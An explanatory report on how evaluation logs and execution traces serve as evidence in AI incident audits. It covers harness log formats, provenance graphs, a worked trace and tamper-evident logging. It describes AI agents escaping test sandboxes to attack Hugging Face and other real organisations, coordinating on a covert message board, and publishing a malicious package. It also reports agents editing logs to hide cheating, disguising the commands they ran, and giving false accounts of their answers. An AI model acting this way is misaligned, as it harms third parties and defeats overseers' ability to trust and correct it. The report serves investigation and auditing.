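# Evaluation Logs and Execution Traces as Evidence in AI Incident Reports and Audits

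## What do evaluation logs and execution traces contain?

An evaluation log is the file that test software writes while it tests an AI model. It contains the instructions the model received, the text it produced, the commands it requested, the results of those commands, and the score. Developers use these logs to debug their tests and check their scores. The logs also become evidence when a model does something it should not have done during a test. The incidents that OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed between July and September 2026 gave outsiders a practical reason to ask how much they can establish from such logs.

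An execution trace is the time-ordered record of the steps in a run, including records of those steps from systems other than the test software. A transcript is the part of that record that shows the exchange between the model, its tools and any user. People in the field use these terms more loosely. For example, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which follows a scheme from the AI developer Anthropic, treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms.

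### How a sandboxed evaluation runs

Most of the logs discussed here come from tests of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or reach a network. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and a harness and a sandbox are needed to turn that text into action. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation, passes messages between the model and the tools, and writes the log. The sandbox is an isolated computing environment, often a container (a walled-off system inside a larger machine), meant to keep the model's actions from affecting real systems.

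Inspect is the open-source harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It is a good example because its documentation is public and other testers use parts of it. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt its sandbox software. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it in response to the model's output.

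UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, contains about the smallest agent evaluation possible. The model must find out whether a directory holds a file named "bar.txt". The run goes like this:

1. The harness starts a container, copies the file into it, and sends the model the question together with a description of the one tool available, which lists the files in a directory.
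2. The model replies. Some of the reply may be reasoning text, or chain of thought. Another part is a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and the directory.
3. The harness runs the tool's code, which passes a listing command into the container.
4. The container executes the command and returns the output to the harness.
5. The harness adds the output to the conversation and sends it back to the model, which either makes another tool call or answers.
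6. A scorer, the program or second model that decides whether the run passed, compares the answer with the expected one ("Yes") and records a score.

In a serious evaluation, the loop from step 2 to step 5 can repeat thousands of times. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that a run may also split into sub-agents or parallel branches.

In step 3, the tool's own code runs in the harness's process, and only the command goes into the container. Blocking the container's network access therefore doesn't affect a web-search tool, which runs outside it. UK AISI notes this limit and adds that a tester's custom container configuration replaces Inspect's default one, including its network block. To confirm that a run was sandboxed, a reader of the log therefore needs to check the configuration for each tool.

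The judgement produced in step 6 can be wrong. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 solved through a loophole in the airline policy. The solution failed the test's constraints but solved the user's problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* therefore recommends that the log include what the grader saw, the rubric it applied and the decision it reached.

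### The Inspect log format

Inspect writes one log for each evaluation task, as a compressed file or as plain structured text. UK AISI's *Log Files* and its reference page *inspect_ai.log* list the fields in each log.

| Part of the log | What Inspect records there |
|---|---|
| Identity | Unique identifiers for the evaluation and the run, task name and version, model name, time of creation |
| Configuration | Model settings, limits on messages, tokens and time, type of sandbox and its configuration file, any policy for approving tool calls |
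| Code | The exact revision of the source code, a flag for uncommitted changes, versions of the software packages |
| Samples | For each test item: input, expected answer, message history, events, scores, errors, start and end times |
| Results | Overall metrics computed from the scores |
| Status | Started, success, cancelled or error, with details of any error |
| Changes | Recorded edits to tags and metadata, and changes of settings during the run, with author and time |

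Two of these fields are easy to misread. A status of "success" means that the evaluation finished, regardless of what the model did in it. If the flag for uncommitted changes is on, someone had changed the files since the recorded revision, so the revision number does not fully identify the code that ran.

Most of the detail useful as evidence is in the events. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a model event holds the input sent to the model, the tools available to it and its output. A tool event holds the function called, its arguments and its result. A sandbox event holds the command sent to the container, the exit code and the output. One shell command can therefore leave three entries, which let a reader compare the model's tool call with what the harness ran.

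By default, an Inspect log omits some data. It keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that failed. Sandbox events keep only 100 lines of input and 100 of output. If a command prints more than 10 megabytes, the built-in sandboxes discard the beginning and report no error, so the output "may be silently incomplete", in UK AISI's words. The harness may also shorten a tool's result before the model sees it, and the tool event then records how many bytes were removed. It helps to distinguish data missing from the log from data the model never saw, since they lead to different conclusions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because its software did not pass on all the error messages.

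Bugs in harnesses can also damage the record without any tampering. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists several repairs from the last week of October 2026. Before these fixes, a logged model input could change if the agent later edited a message, sandbox events could go missing from one task while another task was suppressing its own, and an agent's commands could bypass transcript recording. These bugs do not make Inspect unusually bad. Because the institute publishes its fixes and each log stores package versions, an investigator can work out which bugs might apply.

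### Four authors of the record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* groups the contents of a log by whether the benchmark, the scaffold (roughly, the harness) or the model produced them. This grouping works for judging a benchmark score, but an incident can leave records well outside the harness, so separating four layers is more useful when the records serve as evidence.

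The first layer is the model's own text: its reasoning, explanations and final answer. The harness copies this text into the log, and the copy is good evidence that the model produced those words, but it doesn't establish whether they are true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, classes links that rest on such text as "declared", the weakest kind, because a model can cite a passage it never used or act on a stored item it never mentions.

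The harness writes the second layer, which covers the messages, tool calls, returned results and scores. Because Inspect runs outside the sandbox, a model cannot directly write these entries while the isolation holds, though UK AISI itself says agents may one day attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox. A single command may start a script that starts twenty other programs, but the harness records only that command and the text it returns. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool, says that such application-level tracing misses system actions outside the traced process. Records are weaker still when an agent's software reports its own steps. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that these records are evidence only as far as the agent cooperates.

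The third layer of records comes from infrastructure: the operating system under the container, the network equipment, and the identity systems that log which credential opened which account. *AgentSpy* works at this layer, recording the system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) and network traffic of the agent and every process it executes, without the agent's help. These records are hard to dispute but also hard to interpret, because a file deletion looks the same whether it was the assigned task or sabotage. *AgentSight* tries to join the two kinds of record for this reason. *AgentLoupe* (2026) criticises tools that follow only the agent's process and its descendants, because an agent can add an entry to the system's scheduler that starts a process long after the agent has exited, and no one connects that process with the agent. *AgentLoupe* instead labels whatever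 the agent touches and lets the label spread from there.

The fourth layer comes from outside parties whose systems the agent interacted with. A company's web server logs the requests it receives, and its login system logs the accounts that sign in. These records normally show an address or a credential but don't indicate that an AI model was using it. They are valuable because the tester neither wrote them nor holds them.

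Who or what wrote a record affects its weight as evidence for two reasons. The author can record only what it could observe, and the record is worth less if the party whose conduct is in question could have shaped it. A model's statement that it stayed inside the sandbox fails on both counts. A firewall's log of outgoing connections is much stronger evidence, though it doesn't show what each connection was for. Ezell and colleagues add that investigators need documentation of the system and information about its tools as well as activity logs, since the name of a tool call means little to someone who doesn't know what the tool does.

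A record's provenance is the documented account of which system wrote it, when and from what inputs, and who has held it since. A record has integrity if no one has altered it since it was created. A body of records is complete if it covers all the relevant activity. Records corroborate each other if they agree and come from systems that do not depend on each other, so two reports that both rely on the same harness log do not corroborate each other, however closely they agree.

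A log can have one of these properties and lack the rest. For example, an unaltered Inspect log made with the default settings has integrity but is incomplete. Integrity also depends on safeguards outside the log, because anyone with write access can load an Inspect log, change it and save it. Inspect's official editing functions record an author and usually a reason, but the person making the edit supplies the author's name. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared did not report protection against later modification. Without such protection, a trace is about as trustworthy as whoever holds it. Hash chains and digital signatures are designed to make later changes detectable.

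Even when Inspect drops the raw model calls, it normally keeps the identifiers that the model's provider assigned to each request. An investigator can use them to ask the provider to look up the same requests in its own records, which can both fill the gap in the log and corroborate it.

### From a list to a graph

A log lists events in the order they happened. People reading it mostly want to know what depended on what, such as where an answer came from or what led the agent to run a command. The order of events does not settle these questions, because one step can follow another without depending on it.

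Wang and colleagues propose representing a run as a provenance graph with two types of node. Execution units are events, such as a tool call, and have an actor and a time interval. Evidence units are pieces of content, such as a document or a tool's output. One line of an ordinary log often combines the two, so the graph splits it into the call and the output and joins them with an edge labelled "generate". There are nine kinds of edge, including "use", "derive" (one piece of content is a transformation of another), "support" and "depend-on". Two nodes are not joined merely because one came after the other.

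Each edge is also labelled with its origin. The harness emits "instrumented" edges during the run, and these can be read directly from the log. A person or a model adds "inferred" edges afterwards, and "declared" edges rest on the agent's word. A "depend-on" edge is always inferred, because it means that the agent would have acted differently without a given input. Establishing that takes more than reading the log, such as replaying the run with the input removed. The graph's basic structure is therefore reliable, but its most interesting connections are judgements, so Wang and colleagues warn against giving it a single accuracy figure.

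*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a working tracer for coding agents. It runs beside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, copies the session transcript unchanged, and sorts it by fixed rules into trace records. A second AI agent then groups the records and connects them with edges such as "uses", "produces", "checked_by" and "supports", so that a reviewer can follow a final claim back to the file or command behind it. In one of the paper's two demonstrations, the path leads from a finding about air quality through tables and a plot to the source data. Kim and colleagues treat the trace records as reliable without the groups and edges, which they consider an interpretation.

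### A worked trace

In the following invented trace, an agent must recover a lost access code from a practice machine. The testers wrote their own container configuration and forgot the network block. An investigator has merged all the surviving records by timestamp.

| Line | Time | Record | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:01 | Reasoning text: the notes file may contain the code | Model's own text |
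| 2 | 14:02:03 | Tool call reads the notes file; result: "if the code is missing, run the restore script" | Harness |
| 3 | 14:02:09 | Tool call runs the restore script; output: "restored ORCHID-7" | Harness |
| 4 | 14:02:10 | Container connects to an outside address and receives 48 kilobytes | Infrastructure |
| 5 | 14:02:31 | Final answer: the code is ORCHID-7, found in the notes file | Model's own text |
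| 6 | 14:02:32 | Scorer marks the answer correct | Harness |
| 7 | 14:03:05 | A company's file server logs a 48-kilobyte download by the testers' address | Outside party |

Line 5 contains a code and an account of where it came from. The scorer marked the code correct, but the account is false, because the code does not appear in the notes in line 2 and first appears in the output of line 3. In the graph, the edge from the notes to the answer is declared, and the edge from the script's output to the answer is inferred from the matching text. The inferred edge is much better supported. The trace does not show whether the model was careless or deceptive.

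Lines 4 and 7 very probably record the same download, because the sizes match and the testers' address in line 7 fits a connection that began in their container. If so, the company's clock runs 55 seconds ahead of the testers', and the merged list puts the download after the answer that relied on it. The match counts as corroboration because neither system writes the other's records. The link from line 3 to line 4 is instrumented if the operating system logged that the restore script's own process opened the connection. If the investigator has only the one-second gap as evidence, the link is a plausible inference.

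Lines 1 to 3 contain no sign that the model knew the script would reach a real company's server, which is weak evidence either way. Whether the model ran the script because of the sentence in the notes is a "depend-on" question, and the natural test is to restart the run from line 2 with that sentence removed. If the testers had kept only the harness log, they would have lines 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, which are an unaltered record of a successful run but show no outside contact.

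## What can a log prove about what a model did?

The harness log in the worked trace proves that the agent ran the restore script, but it doesn't prove that the script reached a company's server or show why the agent ran it. An investigator who writes that "the model attacked a company" is making several claims that need different records. The table orders these claims by how much evidence they need, from least to most.

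| Claim | Records needed | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| The model issued an action | The harness's copy of the model's output, ideally matched to the provider's own request records | Treating the model's description of an action as the action |
| The action ran | The tool's result, and operating-system or network records from below the harness | Assuming that a command in the transcript ran as written, or that it worked |
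| It had an effect outside the sandbox | Logs of the affected system, held by its owner | Mistaking a real system for a stand-in, or a stand-in for a real system |
| The model was responsible, rather than its instructions or harness | The full prompt, the network configuration, the credentials supplied, and the model assigned to each run | Blaming the model for something the testers told it to do |
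| The model acted for a certain reason | Reasoning text, checked against its actions and against repeated runs with altered inputs | Accepting the reason the model gave |
| The model tends to act this way | Many comparable runs, including those where nothing went wrong | Generalising from one run |

The table ranks the claims by difficulty, but investigators don't always establish them in that order. In July 2026 the AI hosting company Hugging Face could prove the effects of commands on its own servers before it knew which model had issued them. Anthropic, by contrast, had transcripts of its models' commands that same month and had to work out which real organisations those commands had reached.

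Each claim also has a negative version, such as "the agent took no customer data", which is usually harder to prove. One reliable log entry can establish that an event happened, but to establish that it didn't, an investigator needs records that would have captured it and some assurance that none are missing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intruder that used a malicious dataset to run code on a data-processing server, collected credentials, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers managed together). The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. At that point, what the intruder had done was well established, but the company did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a commercial model with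 its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download.

Hugging Face published its fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the summary, which gives about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. The interactive replay that Hugging Face published with the timeline gives the exact total as 17,613.

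The figure of 17,613 actions is a minimum and includes failed attempts. Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had analysed the "full attacker action log", but on July 27 it described the actions it had been "able to recover" from "some of the agent logs". Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider with a setting that simulates the action without performing it. A log of those requests proves, for example, that the agent issued a deletion command and that the cloud service received it. Because of the setting, nothing was deleted, but a reader who overlooked it could conclude that the deletion took place.

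Where the logs came from also affects their weight as evidence. The agents had broken into a third party's code-testing sandbox and used it as a base, with administrator rights, and Hugging Face retrieved their logs from that machine while stopping the attack. Anyone with administrator rights on a machine can usually change its logs. Hugging Face dealt with this by matching the recovered actions to its own platform logs, which corroborates the actions that touched its systems. It could not check actions that stayed on the outside machine this way, because they left no trace in its own logs. The agents had also encrypted their programs, and the company decoded most but not all of them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions that the record stops when it does because the security team had cut the intruder's network access.

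OpenAI's records cover the part of the incident that Hugging Face could not see. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package registry, and from July 8 they exploited a flaw in that registry to reach the internet. On July 10 one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose more credentials. By July 13 agents had run code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories.

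OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on July 19. While investigating, it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that OpenAI's agents had found. Simon Willison, who built a timeline from OpenAI's later conference talk, points out that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion, and it informed Hugging Face on July 20. The same credentials appeared in both companies' own records, so the match counts as corroboration.

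OpenAI had held relevant records for weeks by then. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the company's research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the registry to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had correct facts but misjudged what those facts meant, and better logging alone would not have prevented that mistake.

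The most unusual evidence in the case is a set of messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents used the registry as a message board, leaving notes at first as files and later as folder names. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for the research organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

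Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent" throughout, which is a reasonable description of what its servers recorded, since separate runs were sharing the same stolen credentials. The board shows that hundreds of runs were involved and that some agents assigned tasks to others. The number of agents is another reason to treat 17,613 actions as a minimum. Divided among 700 agents, that is about 25 actions each, which is few for runs whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues describe as extremely long.

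A fourth set of records came from HiddenLayer (2026), a security firm that had no part in the incident and whose report SC Media also published. HiddenLayer had found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen files. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. Their upload times cover only 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign of about 108 hours, so the collection is limited evidence about the attack as a whole. But HiddenLayer's own system recorded those times, and the files include command output and data copied from Hugging Face's servers. The files are themselves evidence that the agents reached production systems and took data from them.

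#### What the comparison settled

The four sets of records establish the first three claims in the table about as firmly as an outsider could expect: OpenAI's models issued the commands, many of the commands ran, and they affected real systems that belonged to someone else. The extent of the access is less clear. OpenAI reports administrator-level control of one cluster and a privileged foothold in another, whereas HiddenLayer, which relied on the published accounts for this part, describes administrator control across several clusters.

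Some of the agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. Hugging Face's timeline cites OpenAI's blog post for the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, so the evidence for the escape still comes only from OpenAI. HiddenLayer also relied on the published accounts for the general story, and only the files it retrieved are independent evidence.

The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues have better evidence, because the board shows that within hours of its creation the agents had worked out how to generate the "flag", the secret string that counts as proof of success. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts as well and to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Details of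 the scorer might have helped them avoid that rejection, which answer keys would not have done.

Hugging Face could not have seen this from its own logs, because a search through its servers for files about the benchmark looks much the same whichever of the two the agents were after. HiddenLayer found tools for listing the whole cloud account and examining stored disk copies, and says nothing in the files distinguishes this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims. The files are good evidence of what the agents could do and did, but poor evidence of their aims.

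The board and the transcripts have weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they say such agents are often unreliable. They also say their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant communication. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had at least once disguised the command that really ran. The transcript is wrong about what the agent did in those places, and only a record outside the agent's control could correct it.

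### The four Anthropic incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its past evaluations for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 runs. By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

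All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that assesses AI models for security risks. In each test, the model had to find a flag on a machine in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

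Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for employees in the fictional network that included installing a software package that didn't exist, so it created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

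An internal research model caused the third incident. Unable to reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the other three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic says in a later assessment that it has not yet examined this case in the same depth, but does not consider it more severe than the others.

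#### What rests on the tester's records

When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the access. The public knows about these break-ins because Anthropic searched its own files and chose to report what it found. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim detected the attack, preserved evidence and published first.

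The transcripts are still strong evidence for some of the claims. They contain both the model's commands and the replies. If a transcript contains rows from a real company's production database, the model almost certainly reached that database, because the harness had no other source for them. So a harness log can establish an outside effect by itself when a reply contains something that only the real system could have supplied.

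A log can't show the full extent of the damage. A transcript records only what the commands returned, and only the system's owner can check what changed on it. Anthropic's July account of the Opus 4.7 incident mentions data that the model extracted, and the later assessment adds that the model deleted records. Readers learned of the deletion from Anthropic, and they would need the affected company's logs and backups to check whether there was any other damage.

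Those logs may exist, since an organisation's servers may have recorded an intrusion that nobody noticed. But many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks or months, and the January incident came to light in August. PyPI is better placed to confirm its part, because its own security systems removed the malicious package.

Anthropic has taken two steps that let others check its interpretation of the transcripts. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can examine the commands the model issued in the most serious case. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. METR's review can correct Anthropic's interpretation and might find runs that the company missed. But corroboration would still require records from the affected organisations, or network logs kept by someone else.

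Anthropic has already changed its interpretation of the incidents once, although the commands in the transcripts did not change. In July it called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment, partly because Claude had treated the systems it reached as simulated. It later withdrew its claims about what the model believed, because they rested only on what the model had written, and now describes the behaviour as misaligned.

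### Attribution between model, harness and environment

Attribution involves identifying which model took an action and, separately, deciding how much of the action came from the model and how much from its instructions, the software around it or the environment the testers built.

Identification was harder than usual in the Hugging Face case because two models took part. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and some of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's servers could not distinguish the two models because the servers recorded credentials, which the agents had posted on a shared board for anyone to use. Inside OpenAI, many runs also shared one credential for the package registry, so a log organised by credential would group those runs together.

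To link a particular command to a model, an investigator would have to match the server's entry to a transcript by time, content and returned data, then look up which model OpenAI had assigned to that run, information only OpenAI had. The names on the message board help investigators follow individual agents, but the agents chose those names themselves. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent.

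A model's responsibility for what it did is a matter of degree. The agents in the ExploitGym runs had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task. Both facts suggest that the models were responsible. But OpenAI had given the agents a shared registry, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. OpenAI also reports that the agents that set up the July board had been trained while an earlier board and an unintended route to the internet were available. The environment therefore contributed to the agents' behavior during both training and the test.

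In the Anthropic incidents, the path to the internet was already open, so more of the responsibility lies with the people who built and ran the tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the builder's account, focusing on the scenario whose domain name matched a real one. Irregular attributes the match to a human oversight. It says models from several of its customers targeted the real domain, but stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs.

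Models from several companies left the simulation in the same scenario, so the scenario must be part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because most runs in it went as intended. To separate the causes, an investigator would compare different models under identical conditions, then rerun the same model with a clearer prompt or a working target.

Irregular concludes that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most advanced models could have broken into it. This is a good argument about the models' capability but a weak one about their behaviour, because being able to break into a site doesn't explain why a model continues after noticing that the site is real.

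The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says that the model received the target's name and the internal addresses where it would find it. Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Both can be true, because telling a model where the target is doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But Irregular's account suggests that the model ignored directions it had been given, while Anthropic's suggests that it lacked a limit it should have had. To decide between these conclusions, it would help a lot to have the exact prompt, together with network records showing whether the simulated target was working during those four runs. If the target was down, the model couldn't have reached it even with correct directions.

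Irregular also says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. This fits the incident with the matching domain but not everything Anthropic reported, since Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Anyone counting incidents across companies needs to know whether each source counts scenarios, affected organisations or runs. Anthropic's four incidents, for example, include seven runs.

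Counting is also the main difficulty with the last claim in the table, that a model tends to act in a certain way. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures are six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. These rates measure how often such incidents turned up in testing, which helps in deciding how to search for them. They do not measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it gets the chance, because most of the runs may have offered no comparable chance. Estimating that probability requires knowing in how many runs the intended target was out of reach and a real system was available instead.

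The incident runs can't be used to estimate the missing rate either, because investigators selected them for having gone wrong. Opus 4.7 kept attacking in all four of its runs on the list, but a run in which it had left the real company alone would not have been included. A reassuring run can also mislead. In July Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped on realising that its target was real, and took this as grounds for cautious optimism. When its researchers later restarted that model from points in the same transcript, it went on attacking in most of the new attempts.

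## How can a log be shown to be genuine and unaltered?

The investigations of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents relied mainly on transcripts that the developers themselves had stored. Anyone who uses such a file as evidence needs to check where it came from and whether it has been altered. Cryptographers developed many of the methods for doing this in the 1990s for business documents and computer logs. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these methods to AI agents.

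### Keeping the log out of the model's reach

The simplest protection is to have a system outside the sandbox write the log, as Inspect does. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often edited the log files they could reach inside their containers, hoping to remove evidence of cheating. The edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. For July 7 to 13, Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in changing an earlier entry in those transcripts. The agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure in the following days, so they could have succeeded later.

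Append-only storage further protects a log against an agent that gains write access, because it accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. However, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that such "write only" devices are secure only if they work correctly. An administrator who controls the storage can also often switch the restriction off. Cryptographic methods make changes visible to someone who checks the log, but don't prevent them.

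### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to everything before it:

`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. The table applies the formula to three entries from the worked trace of the lost access code. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

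| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Content after an edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the notes file | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent runs the restore script | b904 | Agent lists the directory | 2fd8 |
| 3 | Agent answers ORCHID-7 | 51aa | Unchanged | e036 |

Suppose someone rewrites entry 2 to hide the restore script. A checker who recomputes the chain gets 2fd8 where the log has b904, which reveals the edit. If the editor also replaces b904 with 2fd8, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the checker gets e036 and the log has 51aa.

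But if someone deletes entry 3 together with its hash, the two remaining entries still produce 7c1e and b904, so the shortened log passes every check. The checker can detect the deletion only with outside information, such as a copy of 51aa that someone stored elsewhere beforehand.

Someone who controls the whole log can also rewrite entry 2 and replace both later hashes with 2fd8 and e036. The chain is then valid, and again only someone who kept the old value 51aa can detect the change. A hash chain held only by one organisation therefore does not protect outsiders from that organisation. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which still require outsiders to trust the operator.

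*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured these weaknesses on a simulated log of 10,000 agent events. When events were edited and deleted at ten positions, the hash chain alone caught the changes at nine. It missed changes to the last event, because each entry in this version of the chain stores only the hash of the entry before it, and no entry follows the last. The chain also missed every fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people. Each version is a valid chain, so a checker needs an outside hash to compare them with. These results should hold for real logs too, because they follow from how a hash chain works.

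A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, so converting an Inspect log from its compressed format to plain text changes the hash even if the content stays the same. An evaluator should therefore hash and keep the original file, whatever format people later use to read the log.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to detect changes to earlier log entries after an attacker takes over the logging machine. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from that one with a one-way function, and then erases the old key. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so any change to the first 500 entries will show, but the attacker can write anything from entry 501 onwards. The method also doesn't prevent an operator who kept the first key from altering entries undetected.

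### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain from the start requires every entry in it, but an AI developer may be willing to show an auditor one evaluation transcript and not 100,000 others. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing the new results in pairs until a single value, called the root, remains.

With four entries, the logger can prove that entry 2 belongs to the tree by supplying the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The checker hashes entry 2, combines it with those hashes in order, and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a set the size of Anthropic's 141,006 evaluation runs, 18 hashes would be enough. *Right to History* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with showing that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

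Crosby and Wallach require the logger to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. The second proof reveals whether the log's history has been rewritten, but only if auditors keep old roots and keep requesting proofs. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that records websites' security certificates, uses this design on a very large scale.

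Bindschaedler and colleagues add encryption to their tree. The log itself holds hashes and basic details such as the tool name and time, and the operator stores the contents separately, encrypting each event under a different key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets only those three keys. This could suit developers who treat transcripts as trade secrets, but the design leaves the model's reasoning out of the record, partly because model providers may forbid logging it. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed the agents' reasoning to work out what they were trying to do, so an evaluator who adopts the design should record it too.

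A Merkle proof shows that a transcript was in the set when the developer computed the root, but not that the developer put every run into the set.

### Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses

To create a digital signature, the holder of a secret key uses it to sign a file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a harness signs each log when the run ends, a later reader can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact file. The key has to stay outside the sandbox, because an agent that obtained it could sign forged logs. A developer that holds its own key can also sign a rewritten log.

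On July 13, agents in the OpenAI incident published public keys under 19 names on their message board, and by the end of the day they had signed just over 400 messages. Such signatures can reveal an impostor posting under another agent's name, but they can't show which run or model was behind a name, because the agents made the keys themselves.

A log's timestamps don't prove when it was written, because an operator can set a computer's clock to any time. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), an author can prove that a document was created after a certain moment by including something nobody could have predicted before then, and that it existed before a certain moment by using it to cause an event that other people can observe. An evaluator could do both by putting a newly published random number in the log's first entry and sending the final hash to an outside party as soon as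 the run ends, which leaves little time to rewrite the log.

A timestamp authority can act as the outside party. Under the usual standard, RFC 3161, it receives only the log's hash, adds the time and signs the result, so it never sees the log itself. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines such a timestamp with a signature and a Merkle log to seal the complete record of an agent session. The timestamp shows that the file existed by the stated time, but not that the times recorded inside it are correct, because those come from the harness's own clock.

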